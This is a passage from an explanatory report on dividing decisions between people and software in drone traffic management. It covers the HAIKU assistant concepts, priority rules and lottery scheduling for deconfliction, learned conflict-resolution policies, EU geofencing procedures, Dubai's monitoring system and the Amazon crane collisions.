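Now suppose the software also does the framing, which changes only the top row of the matrix. The software detects the helicopter descending short of the hospital and classifies this as an early approach to the usual landing pad. The coordinator still chooses the size and type of the geofence, but every option on the screen surrounds the hospital, so drones continue to fly over the school.

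Lundberg applied the matrix to six concepts for digital assistants in aviation, using online workshops to analyse one key scenario for each. Most of the assistants covered several levels of automation. The six levels of thinking helped to show where the central work lay for both the human and the AI, so the assessment could identify what was being controlled as well as who was in control. The matrix describes how work is divided but does not show which division is safe.

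#### A test with controllers of crewed aircraft

*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study of conventional air traffic control, which tested prototypes of an assistant for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. Two controllers tried the prototypes in a simulator while other participants watched and commented. The group included controllers with 25 and 35 years of experience. The assistant prompted controllers for decisions in dialogue boxes with a timer, and took a default action if they did nothing.

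The participants accepted an assistant that coordinated a flight with the neighbouring sector. They were less willing to accept one that asked to take over an aircraft's route and resolve its conflicts with three others. Any of the three could request a change at any time, and the controllers did not know how the assistant would respond. They also worried about losing their skills if it handled most situations and returned only the difficult ones.

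The controllers and researchers then designed a more modest assistant. It watches a flight that has to detour around restricted airspace and alerts the controller when a direct route becomes available, which can take 30 minutes. The controller then spends about ten seconds checking the direct route for other traffic. The participants trusted the assistant to check for restricted airspace but not for conflicts with other aircraft.

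Both checks are level 2 work that the assistant could perform at the same level of automation, so they would occupy the same cell of the matrix. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference in trust. The controllers may have been judging the familiar software tools behind each check, or been more cautious because one check serves safety and the other efficiency. The study tested neither explanation, and it had too few participants to show what controllers in general would accept. Conflicts between small drones would also leave less time for a ten-second check.

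### HAIKU's assistant for drone traffic

The HAIKU project ran from September 2022 to August 2025. It cost about €8.2 million, of which the EU paid €5.8 million, according to its entry in TRIMIS, the European Commission's database of transport research. The project studied six uses of AI in aviation, the third of which was urban air mobility, meaning drones and air taxis in cities.

Linköping University's project page *HAIKU* describes a digital assistant that helps coordinators with repetitive tasks, traffic monitoring and non-standard situations during planning and operations. Linköping led this use case with support from LFV and built on its existing simulator. The project's progress report in the EU research database CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, describes an assistant to an "Urban Air Mobility coordinator" for traffic management.

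*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2024) gives the AI a much larger role. Barry Kirwan works at EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, and took part in HAIKU. Kirwan describes an "executive agent" that monitors and coordinates the city's drones and air taxis and handles most of the traffic, while a human overseer intervenes only when necessary. Kirwan classifies this system as EASA Level 3A.

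*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) calls the AI an executive "manager". *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes the use case as an early concept study of AI controlling drone traffic with very little human interaction.

These descriptions imply different jobs for the person. An assistant helps a coordinator who is managing the traffic, so if it fails, the coordinator has more to do. An executive AI manages the traffic itself, so if it fails, the overseer has to take over a job they were not doing a moment earlier. The overseer also depends on the AI, or on a separate monitor, to raise an alert at the right time.

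The difference would also matter to a regulator, because the human keeps less authority at Level 3A than at Level 2. The descriptions of an assistant could fit Level 1 or Level 2, depending on what the software may do before the coordinator gives approval. Neither the Linköping page nor the progress report gives a level for the drone assistant.

HAIKU's assistant for airport control towers, which Kirwan places at 2A, also acts unless someone objects. It proposes changes to the runway sequence and carries them out if the controller does nothing for a short time. A tower controller deals with a few aircraft and can follow each change, but someone overseeing a city's drones would not follow every flight, so the same default would leave far more decisions unexamined.

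The two descriptions of the drone use case may describe one system at different levels. In "The Computer in Brussels", software and drones handle individual movements without asking Sam, so at levels 1 and 2 the automation is close to Kirwan's executive. At level 3 it gives her tools to restructure the airspace, so it is closer to an assistant. A completed LACC-LOA matrix would show whether HAIKU's design worked this way. The project's descriptions do not specify who would set priorities between drones, decide whether a situation is an emergency or choose the response to one.

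#### What HAIKU tested

By February 2024, halfway through the project, HAIKU's researchers had developed 17 concepts for assistants across aviation and built simple prototypes for four of the six use cases. The drone assistant was not one of the four, but they had made a first mock-up of its interface. They had also run a first validation session for every use case. CORDIS records that the team collected and analysed data in the drone assistant's session, but gives no interface details, participant numbers or results for it.

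The project's publication list on CORDIS, *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, includes two validation reports. The second covers the tests after the first round and the final concept for each use case. The published descriptions of the drone assistant show what its designers intended, but not whether coordinators noticed problems sooner, made better decisions or could overrule it in time.

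HAIKU's most developed guidance for designers is a set of human factors requirements, conditions a system should meet to suit its users. The set contained 160 questions in nine areas in 2024 and 165 requirements in eight areas by 2025. Kirwan reports applying them to three prototypes (two for cockpits and one for a control tower), none of which was the drone assistant.

Reviewers apply the requirements as a group: a designer, an AI developer, a human factors specialist and at least one person who would use the system. For each question, they decide whether the design meets the requirement, needs to change or is too early in development to judge. One question, for example, is whether alerts get the user's attention without startling them. The reviewers also chart what the human and the AI each do during a task, then look for points where the two could lose coordination. Kirwan and colleagues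 found that each analysis took one to five days and worked best when licensed staff could try a simulation or mock-up. For drone traffic, reviewers would have to find substitutes for licensed staff.

Several findings from the tower assistant would also apply to a drone control room. Some controllers missed the arrows that marked a change in the runway sequence. The reviewers also considered a broken connection between the AI and the display, which would leave the controller looking at an outdated sequence. They concluded that the controller must always be able to see whether the connection is working. A drone coordinator with an outdated map would face the same danger, and drone traffic moves much faster relative to the size of the area.

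The reviewers also examined shift changes, when an incoming controller has to understand the AI's current plan immediately. They recommended adding a briefing about the assistant to the handover checklist. In a drone control room, that briefing would have to include every temporary geofence and altitude rule the previous coordinator had set. Otherwise, the new coordinator might unknowingly remove a restriction that a helicopter still needed.

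The reviewers asked whether anyone had evaluated the fatigue caused by sustained work with the AI, but marked the question "not applicable" because the tower assistant did not require sustained performance. That answer would probably not apply to an overseer who watches a mostly automatic system for a whole shift and intervenes only when necessary, because that job consists largely of sustained attention.

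## Who resolves conflicts between drones

An overseer who steps in only when necessary can change only what the software hasn't already settled. Resolving a conflict between two drones takes six steps: setting the priority rules, predicting the conflict, choosing which drone yields, choosing its manoeuvre, commanding the manoeuvre and confirming that it worked. People and software can divide these steps in many ways, depending largely on how much time remains before the drones meet.

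The table shows who holds each step in the United States. The tactical column mostly describes proposals.

| Step | Strategic deconfliction | Tactical deconfliction | Detect and avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set priority rules | Operators, by agreement; researchers have tested four national tiers | Engineers, when they design the software | The FAA, through right-of-way rules |
| Predict the conflict | Suppliers' software | A supplier's software or software on each aircraft | Sensors and software, or a person watching the sky |
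| Choose which drone yields | The priority rule, then filing order or (proposed) a lottery | A fixed rule or a learned policy | The drone yields to crewed aircraft; a proposed rule would sometimes reverse this |
| Choose the manoeuvre | The operator picks a new route or time, or software imposes a delay | Software | The drone, its ground station, the operator's staff or a supplier |
| Command it | The operator or its software files the new plan | Software, with or without human approval | Whoever chose the manoeuvre, or the drone's autopilot |
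| Confirm it | The supplier accepts the plan | Conformance monitoring | Sensors, or a person watching |

The table does not include an area-wide coordinator. In the Linköping scenario, however, Sam fills part of the role in the top row, because reserving airspace for one company amounts to writing a temporary priority rule.

### Settling overlaps before take-off

Strategic deconfliction is already in commercial use. Drone companies around Dallas formed committees, agreed on shared principles and built a framework that did not depend on government services. According to CANSO, their work persuaded the FAA to accept the service. CANSO counts some 15 companies and around 5,000 flights a day. sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a company press release, reports nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month between the delivery company Flytrex and other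 operators. This figure shows how busy the shared airspace is but does not measure how many collisions the system prevented.

Each plan reserves four-dimensional volumes of airspace, with time as the fourth dimension. Suppose a parcel drone's plan reserves the air 60 to 90 metres above a park from 10:04 to 10:07. Another company has already filed a plan for a drone carrying blood, which reserves 80 to 110 metres above the same park from 10:06 to 10:09. When the parcel company's supplier checks the plan, it finds that the two volumes overlap by ten metres for one minute. If medical flights have priority, the parcel plan must change. If the two flights rank equally, the earlier plan normally stands, so the parcel plan would again have to change. If the parcel company had filed first, its plan would normally stand only if the two flights ranked equally.

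Accounts differ on how much people still do to resolve conflicts. According to DroneLife, Flytrex says operators exchange plans and adjust flight paths automatically, without manual coordination between companies. CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025) describes operators in Dallas resolving conflicts manually, case by case. Practice may have changed between the two accounts, or both could be true if software finds the overlap and a company's own staff pick the new departure time.

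Manual approval is more entrenched around American military bases, where people have coordinated drone flights by email. The military is now moving to automated strategic deconfliction there, with automatic approvals "where appropriate" (DroneLife, 2026), though someone will still have to decide where they are appropriate.

#### Four tiers and a lottery

CNA, a nonprofit research organisation, tested priority rules for the FAA. It ran live flights near Fairbanks, Alaska, in July 2025 and simulated busier days. The rules ranked flights in four tiers, from lowest to highest: parcel deliveries and routine data collection, infrastructure inspections, urgent public-safety work such as monitoring an oil spill, and emergencies such as search and rescue. A higher-tier flight displaced a lower-tier one that had not yet taken off, but even an emergency flight could not displace a drone already in the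 air. The software resolved every conflict by delaying a flight rather than changing its altitude or route.

Operators declared their own priority tier, so it is unclear who would stop a company from calling a parcel urgent. CNA gives an example of this temptation, in which a flight's priority is changed to "emergency" so that it can leave at once because time is short.

As their designers intended, the tiers cut cancellations among high-priority flights, by 91 per cent in simulations of 250 flights a day. Cancellations across all flights rose by about 16 per cent, because more than nine in ten flights were in the lowest tier. The choice of tiers therefore determined which flights were most likely to be cancelled under congestion, long before any two drones came into conflict.

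Within a tier, CNA compared two ways of choosing which flight yields. Under "first filed, first served", the flight filed later yields. When a high-priority flight displaces a parcel drone, its new departure time may clash with another parcel flight, which then has to move too, and the disruption spreads. The second method, a lottery, limits this by processing plans in hourly batches. Shortly before each hour, the software puts that hour's flights in random order within each tier and schedules them one by one. Once the hour starts, no new plan can displace them. In the simulations, the lottery cut cancellations by 84 per cent but increased the number of rescheduled flights by 86 per cent.

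The lottery can delay emergency flights, because a flight filed in the same hour as its intended departure has to wait for the next hour, whatever its tier. CNA's simulated emergency flights all filed 15 minutes ahead, so with departures spread evenly over the hour, about three-quarters of these flights would have to wait. CNA suggests studying a hybrid in which emergency flights skip the lottery.

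Temporary airspace closures outranked every tier. In one live run, a closure caused a 30-minute delay to a mock emergency flight taking a defibrillator to a hiker. The pilot recorded the delay as 60 minutes. Pilots could not see closures on their tablets, and the procedure gave nobody authority to make an exception.

#### What the pilots did

The software rescheduled flights and then informed the pilots, who clicked to acknowledge the change. Their average response time was more than two minutes early in the trial and less than one minute later. Some acknowledgements took up to 17 minutes, often because the pilot was preparing or flying a drone. The pilots preferred the lottery partly because its messages came at predictable times, whereas under "first filed, first served" a new departure time could arrive minutes before take-off.

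On the last day, CNA let pilots file missions when they liked. The priority rule determined which flights should yield, but the commercial pilot still controlled the drone. Higher-priority flights displaced the pilot's deliveries so often that the pilot combined several into one flight, which went outside the volumes in the filed plans.

Flights that followed the script also strayed, with an average of 21 per cent of each flight path outside its reserved volume. The industry standard requires drones to stay inside 95 per cent of the time. The planning tablet was not connected to the software that controlled the drones, so pilots copied the boundaries by eye and relied on radio calls and different altitudes to stay safe. Integrating the two systems would probably remove much of this error, as CNA expects, but resolving a conflict between plans does not by itself keep two drones apart.

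This evidence comes directly from drone traffic, but it concerns pilots who each managed their own flights. They could not see other companies' plans but wanted to, partly to understand why the software kept changing their own. CNA's live results come from single runs of 20 flights, five of them simulated, and rain and wildfire smoke interrupted several days.

#### When many plans change together

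CNA used one program to resolve every conflict, whereas the American network has several suppliers. In Jessen's simulation of 40 flights replanning at once, a drone in the air had one minute to get a new plan accepted, and the conflict check alone could take nearly half of that time. An operator would also have to find a new route, accept it and send it to the drone within the same minute.

The race between suppliers also changes what "first come, first served" means. A plan succeeds when its supplier finishes the check first, even if a competitor's customer filed earlier. A supplier could gain an advantage by moving its computers to get a faster connection to the directory. Connection speed can therefore decide which drone yields, although no coordinator would have chosen it as a priority rule. Jessen concludes that the network needs some way to synchronise suppliers or put urgent replanning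 first.

### Twenty seconds for a decision

Conflicts in flight leave less time to respond. Suppose two drones are flying towards each other at 20 metres per second each and must stay at least 60 metres apart. Software detects the conflict when they are 1,200 metres apart. They can fly 1,140 metres closer before reaching the 60-metre limit, which takes 28.5 seconds at their combined speed of 40 metres per second. If the avoiding manoeuvre takes 8 seconds, 20.5 seconds remain to alert someone, judge the situation and send the command.

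An undistracted pilot takes 12.5 seconds on average to react to another aircraft, according to a US Navy study cited in *There’s More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye*, an FAA article for drone pilots. A coordinator who took as long would have 8 seconds left, though someone responding to an alert on a screen may be faster or slower than a pilot looking for traffic. Conventional air traffic controllers in the Linköping team's study needed about ten seconds to check one direct route for other aircraft. Two such checks would take nearly all the available time, even without a second alert.

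At this pace, a coordinator could plausibly approve or reject a manoeuvre the software had worked out. Designing one from scratch would be much harder, since the coordinator would also have to check that the detour did not cause another conflict. Predicting the conflict is a job for software, which can compare every pair of drones several times a second. A person can send the command with one click, but a late click could contradict a manoeuvre the drone has already begun. A person can also check that the manoeuvre worked, though if it failed there would be time only for detect and avoid.

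Priority rules have to be set before a conflict alert appears. A regulator or city can spend days deciding whether medical drones go before parcel drones, and a coordinator can spend hours deciding how many flights may use a busy crossing. Neither could settle those questions properly in 20 seconds while also choosing a manoeuvre.

Earlier decisions also determine how long a coordinator has to judge a conflict. If the drones detected each other at 600 metres, only 5.5 seconds would remain for human judgement. If a speed limit slowed both drones to 10 metres per second, 49 seconds would remain at the original detection distance. A coordinator's veto may therefore be more useful if the coordinator can also set speed limits in advance.

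### Software that learned to keep aircraft apart

Engineers can write tactical rules by hand, such as "slow down if the aircraft ahead is closer than 300 metres". They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. In an early example, *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM* (urban air mobility), Chen, Evans and colleagues (2023) simulated air taxis rather than small drones, all at the same altitude on three routes that merged or crossed.

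Each aircraft's software received that aircraft's speed, heading and distance to its destination. For other aircraft within 1,500 metres, it received the same three quantities plus how far away they were. The software could make its aircraft speed up, slow down or hold its speed. All the aircraft used the same learned policy.

The reward consisted entirely of penalties, which the software learned to minimise:

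- Coming within 150 metres of another aircraft cost 1 point at each step. Between 150 and 500 metres, the penalty shrank as the distance grew.
- Every step in the air cost a small amount, and failing to arrive within the maximum flying time cost 1 point. Without this penalty, the aircraft could have learned to crawl along at minimum speed.
- Every change of speed cost a small amount, to discourage constant braking and accelerating.

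These numbers act as priority rules. Raising the time penalty would make the software more likely to let drones pass close together to shorten a flight. The engineers chose the numbers before training, and a coordinator watching the traffic would see only their effects.

The engineers also decided which aircraft yields. When two aircraft approached a merging point and each treated the other as an obstacle, either could slow down while the other sped up, but if both did the same, they remained in conflict. Training was unstable because the software could not choose between the two solutions. Chen and colleagues fixed this by letting each aircraft react only to those ahead of it, so the one behind slowed down. The software then had to learn only when and how much to change speed.

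#### How well it worked

Training took 150,000 simulated rounds of 30 flights each and about four hours on two graphics cards. Chen and colleagues then tested the policy with a strategic scheduler that delayed departures to limit how many aircraft reached each bottleneck in any 200-second window. They increased the limit until estimated mid-air collisions exceeded 0.94 per 100,000 flight hours, a target taken from general aviation.

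| Tactical method | Most aircraft per window that met the target | Estimated collisions per 100,000 hours at 8 per window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 112.65 |
| Hand-written rules | 4 | 242.24 |
| Learned policy | 7 | 3.70 |

In heavy traffic with no limit on how many aircraft could enter the bottlenecks, the hand-written rules caused over four times as many estimated collisions as doing nothing. Aircraft slowed to their minimum speed, blocked those behind them and had no way to avoid a collision. The learned policy did about as badly as doing nothing in the same traffic. It was safe only when something else kept the traffic thin enough, so setting the limit for each bottleneck is one of the most important decisions in the system. A person could set that limit hours ahead, with time to think.

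The collision figures assume that an onboard collision avoidance system, which the simulation did not include, reduces collisions by a factor of 200. Actual collisions were too rare to count, so Chen and colleagues counted near misses, multiplied them by the chance that a near miss becomes a collision, and then applied this reduction. Without it, the learned policy's 0.66 collisions per 100,000 hours at the seven-aircraft limit would become 132. A small drone with less capable avoidance equipment would not get the full reduction. The hand-written rules used for comparison were also deliberately simple and could only change speed, so the results do not show that learned software outperforms the best rules an engineer could write.

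Developers are still working on the tactical layer. A NASA-funded team at Cornell University calls it the "missing piece" of drone traffic management. The team built a virtual city to test separation software in heavy traffic, and NASA describes work to connect the simulation to real drones in flight. *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*, in Aviation Week, covers a company developing a "digital air traffic controller" that the company says could do the same job as traffic grows.

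### Giving way to crewed aircraft

A person can carry out all the remaining steps of detect and avoid when the drone is in sight. The remote pilot, sometimes with an observer, sees a helicopter, moves the drone out of its way and watches it pass. Beyond visual line of sight, sensors have to find the helicopter, and software has to predict whether the paths will meet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why can't large drones just fly with regular air traffic?* explains that on large uncrewed aircraft, this equipment can help a remote pilot avoid other traffic as long as the radio link works.

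Right-of-way rules decide who yields. Small drones in the United States currently give way to crewed aircraft, but the FAA's proposed Part 108 would give drones priority in some situations. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four exceptions in which the drone would still have to yield:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, a standard aviation transmitter, or another approved device.
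- The encounter takes place in the controlled airspace around busier airports, known as Class B or C.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The drone is over an area in the FAA's highest category of population density.

An ambulance helicopter may land on a school playing field instead of a heliport. In a suburb outside the densest category and away from a busy airport, it would have priority over a parcel drone only if its transmitter were on and working. Otherwise, the helicopter pilot would have to give way to a drone that may be too small to see in time.

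Many commenters on the proposal argued that rules that varied by location would cause confusion, and some objected to making crewed aircraft yield to drones at all. The FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks early in 2026 to hear more about right of way and about detect and avoid. AVweb reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones. The FAA's final rule will determine in advance who yields, and the pilot or software will have to recognise which rule applies during an encounter.

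### Planning ahead or adjusting in flight

Wing, a drone delivery company, and Robinson Helicopter disagree about how to manage increasingly crowded low-altitude airspace. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* says they differ over strategic deconfliction and dynamic deconfliction, which adjusts flights as the situation changes. Wing and other companies share airspace around Dallas by exchanging plans. Robinson builds light helicopters, which often fly low and may change course at short notice.

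Planning ahead suits deliveries between known places and leaves people time to set and question priorities. Its main weakness is that it depends on operators taking part and following their plans. *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*, from Airbus's innovation centre Acubed, reports that when participation fell to 75 per cent, the safety benefit fell by 25 per cent in simple traffic and 41 per cent in complex traffic. The larger loss is close to the 44 per cent expected if aircraft met at random, since both would have filed a plan in only 56 per cent of encounters. In CNA's trial, people relied on sight to keep drones clear of helicopters and other aircraft outside the system.

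Adjusting in flight can deal with such aircraft, wind and late departures. Mehrnaz Sabet, who leads the Cornell team, compares it with driving, where motorists know their destination but don't agree their route with every other driver before leaving. But drivers share traffic lights, lanes and rules about who goes first, and drones would need equivalent rules in their software. Fixed-wing drones also can't stop to avoid a conflict, as cars can. A coordinator would have so little time for each decision that they could do little more than veto it.

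Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that neither tactical software nor scheduling is enough on its own in dense traffic. Tactical software failed without a limit on the number of aircraft, while scheduling alone met the safety target only by letting one aircraft at a time through each bottleneck. When the two are combined, every change of speed in flight makes arrival times less predictable, which weakens the schedule.

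Commercial UAV News says the FAA's model for low-altitude airspace has a preflight layer and a layer for coordinating changes in flight. The publication expects few requests for changes compared with the traffic that conventional controllers handle. That would make a human role more realistic if the requests were spread over the day, but they can also come all at once. For example, if a helicopter diverts to a school, every drone nearby needs a new path within the same minute.

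## Who sets, watches and enforces geofences

When a helicopter diverts to a school, a coordinator has no time to reroute forty drones one by one, but can give them all the same instruction at once by setting a geofence around the school. Janisch distinguishes geofences from "geozones", the broader European term for any area with extra restrictions on drones. In Janisch's strict sense, a geofence keeps out every drone, and a dynamic geofence does so only for a short time. The word can also mean a boundary with exceptions, such as the one in the Linköping scenario that let only television drones into a stadium.

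### Human decisions at either end

Running a geofence takes six steps. The table shows who performs each one in U-space, where *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* sets most of the rules.

| Step | Who does it in U-space | Human or machine |
|---|---|---|
| Set the boundary | National and other authorities; an air traffic controller for some short closures | Human |
| Publish it | A shared data feed called the common information service, then each service provider | Machine, using data from the authorities |
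| Monitor drones | Service providers' software | Machine |
| Raise an alert | Service providers' software, which warns the operator, other operators nearby and air traffic services | Machine |
| Enforce it | The service provider changes or withdraws the flight's authorisation, and the operator moves the drone | Mixed |
| Lift it | Whoever set it, or a preset end time | Human, immediately or in advance |

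Software monitors the boundary and issues warnings, so a company can truthfully call its geofencing automated. But people decide where the boundary runs, which drones are exempt and when the geofence expires. If an official draws the boundary around the wrong field, the software will monitor it as reliably as a correct one.

People also decide how much monitoring there is. Each country chooses whether to require conformance monitoring in a given area, since it is not one of the four mandatory U-space services. Where a country does not require it, operators must still obey the boundaries, but their service providers don't have to run the service that warns them and nearby operators when a drone strays.

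To enforce a geofence, a service provider can withdraw a flight's authorisation within seconds, but the operator's staff or software still has to fly the drone out.

### Closing airspace for a crewed aircraft

In Europe, temporarily moving the boundary between drones and crewed aircraft is called dynamic airspace reconfiguration. A companion regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/665* (2021), gives air traffic control units the power to do this inside controlled airspace. Other authorities can also restrict drone flights, but not through this procedure.

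EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-ATS* (2022), its guidance for air traffic services, tells controllers to use the procedure only if crewed aircraft and drones might collide, because a closure can force drones to land. EASA slides give three examples of reasons for a closure: an emergency, unexpected traffic and a short cut. For a short cut, a controller might have to weigh saving one aircraft a few minutes against interrupting several drone flights.

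Suppose a light aircraft needs to cross a block of drone airspace near an airport. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2022) describes the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The controller warns drone operators, through their service providers, that part of the block will close.
2. The controller publishes the restriction through the common information service.
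3. The service providers stop authorising and activating flights in the closed part. They also check existing authorisations and amend or cancel those that conflict with the closure.
4. The operators fly their drones out or land them.
5. The service providers tell the controller that the closed part is clear.
6. The controller lets the light aircraft in.
7. When the aircraft has left, the controller lifts the restriction and drone flights can resume.

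The controller decides when to close the airspace, when to admit the aircraft and when to reopen. But the decision to admit the aircraft depends on the service providers' report that the drones have left. The providers locate drones mainly from the positions the drones transmit, so they might report the airspace clear while a drone flying illegally without a transmitter is still there.

EASA suggests that the controller first lower the ceiling of the block so that the aircraft can pass above the drones, then close one section down to the ground, and close the whole block only if necessary. The controller should also give priority to special operations, such as police and medical flights, including those flown by drones. This is possible only if the service providers have told the controller which drones are on such missions.

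#### Drones already inside

Except in emergencies, EASA wants drones already flying in airspace that is about to close to be able to finish their flights, on a changed route if necessary. If that would delay the closure too long, operators should at least have time to fly them out of the area or land them safely. Operators choose emergency landing points before take-off and submit them with the flight plan.

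EASA recommends warning operators ten minutes before the closure. Its guidance also includes a further two minutes, but is inconsistent about their purpose. One passage describes them as a final warning before the closure, and another as time to leave after it. On the second reading, a closed volume may still contain drones, so the controller cannot assume it is empty. Two minutes may also be too short to leave. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time, so one 3 kilometres from the nearest edge would have to land inside.

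Van Swalm describes to CANSO a much simpler procedure, in which a controller activates a no-fly zone with a single action and every drone automatically lands or leaves. In EASA's version, one click could start the sequence, but operators still have to respond and service providers have to confirm that the drones have gone. In Janisch's simulations, geofences alone did not convey to the traffic system how controllers wanted drones rerouted.

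An ambulance helicopter two minutes from a school playing field cannot give ten minutes' warning, and if the school is outside controlled airspace, the procedure does not apply. Service providers must still keep checking drone flights against information from air traffic services about crewed aircraft, especially those in an emergency, and change or withdraw authorisations where necessary. Software could therefore clear drones out of the helicopter's way without a person drawing a boundary, if somebody has reported where the helicopter is going.

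### Moves a drone cannot choose

Geofencing software usually reacts when it detects that a drone is about to cross a boundary. The method in *Model Predictive Supervisory Control for Hierarchical and Distributed UAS Traffic Management* (Loures, Raffo and Pena, 2026) instead removes forbidden moves from the options a drone considers when it plans its route.

They use supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering for systems that change in distinct steps, such as "enter the northern corridor". Engineers write a model of what the drones can do and a set of rules the drones must obey. An algorithm then derives a supervisor, a program that blocks any step that would lead to a broken rule but otherwise restricts the drones as little as possible.

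Their map is a network of junctions connected by corridors, at one or more altitudes. The central traffic system tracks every drone, works out which moves to prohibit, and broadcasts them to the fleet as a set, *P*. Prohibited moves include those into a blocked junction or one that another drone occupies.

Each drone then plans several steps ahead, looking for the sequence of moves that minimizes time and energy use, minus a reward for progress on its delivery. The variable *u*(*i*, *t*) is 1 if the drone makes move *i* at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The geofence is one constraint, *u*(*i*, *t*) = 0 for every move *i* in *P* at every step *t*. The drone carries out only the first step of its plan, then plans again.

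A hypothetical parcel drone at a junction can reach its customer through any of three corridors, at a cost of 40 units via a school, 50 via a park and 90 via a river.

- If *P* is empty, the drone takes the school corridor.
- If a coordinator blocks the school, *P* contains the move into the school corridor, and the drone takes the park corridor.
- If another drone is also occupying the park junction, *P* contains both moves, and only the river corridor is left.

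A larger reward for fast delivery could not send the drone past the school, because the reward only affects its choice among permitted moves. But the constraint can make the drone take an unnecessary detour. Because *P* applies to every step of the plan, the drone cannot plan to wait for the park junction to clear, even if the other drone will leave in ten seconds.

#### What a person could still change

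Loures and colleagues do not give a person any role in running the system. Their design would still allow a coordinator to block and unblock junctions, or to change the weight given to time and energy for each drone. To change a rule, engineers would have to derive a new supervisor. The coordinator could not let just one drone through a blocked junction, because blocking closes it to the whole fleet. Even a drone carrying a defibrillator to the school could pass only if somebody had written an exception beforehand.

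The geofences prohibit drones from entering blocked corridors. Blocking the school therefore stops new arrivals but does not make a drone already there leave, so a coordinator would need a separate procedure to clear the area.

Loures and colleagues prove that the drones obey the geofences if every drone has the same up-to-date prohibited set and complies with it, and if the map is right, with corridors that meet only at their ends. The model leaves out gusts that blow a drone out of its corridor, and it leaves out a crane standing in a corridor unless somebody adds it. A coordinator who wanted a new corridor would need a new map and a new supervisor. The researchers leave a map-independent version for future work.

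The tests ran only in simulation, with two drones in one scenario and four in the other. The drones completed all four deliveries in the first and five of six in the second. The main benefit was less computation. In the smaller scenario, a single supervisor for the whole fleet had to represent 444,816 situations and took almost two minutes to derive. The new design had to represent only 570 situations, because engineers derive one supervisor and copy it for each drone. These results suggest that the method could scale to larger fleets, but they do not show that it would keep drones out of a real school's airspace.

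### Dubai's division between software and officials

In Dubai, software monitors for breaches and officials decide whether to penalise them. Gulf News described the Dubai Civil Aviation Monitoring System in 2026, mainly from an interview with Saeed Belhoul, IT director at the emirate's civil aviation authority, so the description is the authority's own account.

Drone operators apply for approval, and the system stores the approved plan and dates. If a flight breaches those terms, the software immediately alerts the operator and the authority, whose duty officer gets a phone notification. Officials then review the alert and issue no violation if a malfunction caused it, such as a fault linked to the weather or altitude pressure. If the breach was genuine, they can suspend the operator's permit until the operator corrects the problem. When a drone flies without approval, the system also notifies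 the police, who send a patrol to find the pilot.

The officials' review protects operators from undeserved penalties, but it does not stop a drone heading for a runway. The operator who has just received the alert is best placed to do that. The authority therefore depends on others to correct the flight, although it keeps full control over penalties.

Belhoul calls the system fully operational but gives no figures for how many alerts it raises, how many are false or how quickly anyone responds. The newspaper calls it AI-powered without explaining what the AI does. Comparing a drone's position with an approved area needs only simple rules. The system won an innovation award from Dubai's transport authority, but the award is not evidence of how well it detects breaches.

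### How geofences fail

Geofences can keep drones away from an obstacle only if somebody has recorded it. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The independent website NTSB Reports reproduces the factual findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American aviation accidents, in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

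Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area for obstacles from rooftops in the morning and around midday. At about 06:58 that morning, they found none. Workers put up the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the first drone hit it at 09:49. The crane's operator stopped work to investigate. The second drone left the delivery centre at 09:56 and hit the crane less than two minutes later. Nobody was hurt.

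The investigators' findings show how obstacle data can go out of date, though they do not mention a geofence or give a probable cause. The crane had been standing for almost two hours, and the next scan was still about two hours away. Seven minutes passed between the first collision and the second take-off, which was enough time to stop the second flight if someone with the authority to hold flights had been told. The findings do not establish when Amazon's staff learned of the first collision. According to Gulf News, Dubai's system also monitors cranes and construction work, which might keep obstacle data up to date if builders report their cranes promptly.

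European rules address old data by requiring service providers to label boundary information with its update time and either a version number or a period of validity. EASA aims for new dynamic restrictions to be available within 5 seconds at least 99 per cent of the time. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time. The 5 seconds exclude the time someone needs to notice an obstacle such as a crane and enter it into the system. Service providers must also check that data is uncorrupted and comes from an authorised source, but these checks can miss wrong coordinates typed by an authorised official.

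A drone's software may also miscalculate the drone's position. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) notes that existing geofences typically rely on the drone's GPS receiver alone. If the receiver is off by 30 metres, a drone can be inside the boundary while its software places it outside. The coordinator's map may show the same error, because it uses the position the drone transmits. Human supervision therefore adds little protection unless the coordinator has an independent source, such as radar or a witness. EASA recommends planning drone flights a set distance inside the limits of U-space airspace. This margin absorbs small errors but reduces the usable space.

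Position errors can also produce false alerts about drones that are where they should be. At about 5,000 flights a day, roughly the traffic around Dallas, one false alert per hundred flights would give officials about 50 to review daily. Frequent false alerts can also make people slower to respond to real ones.

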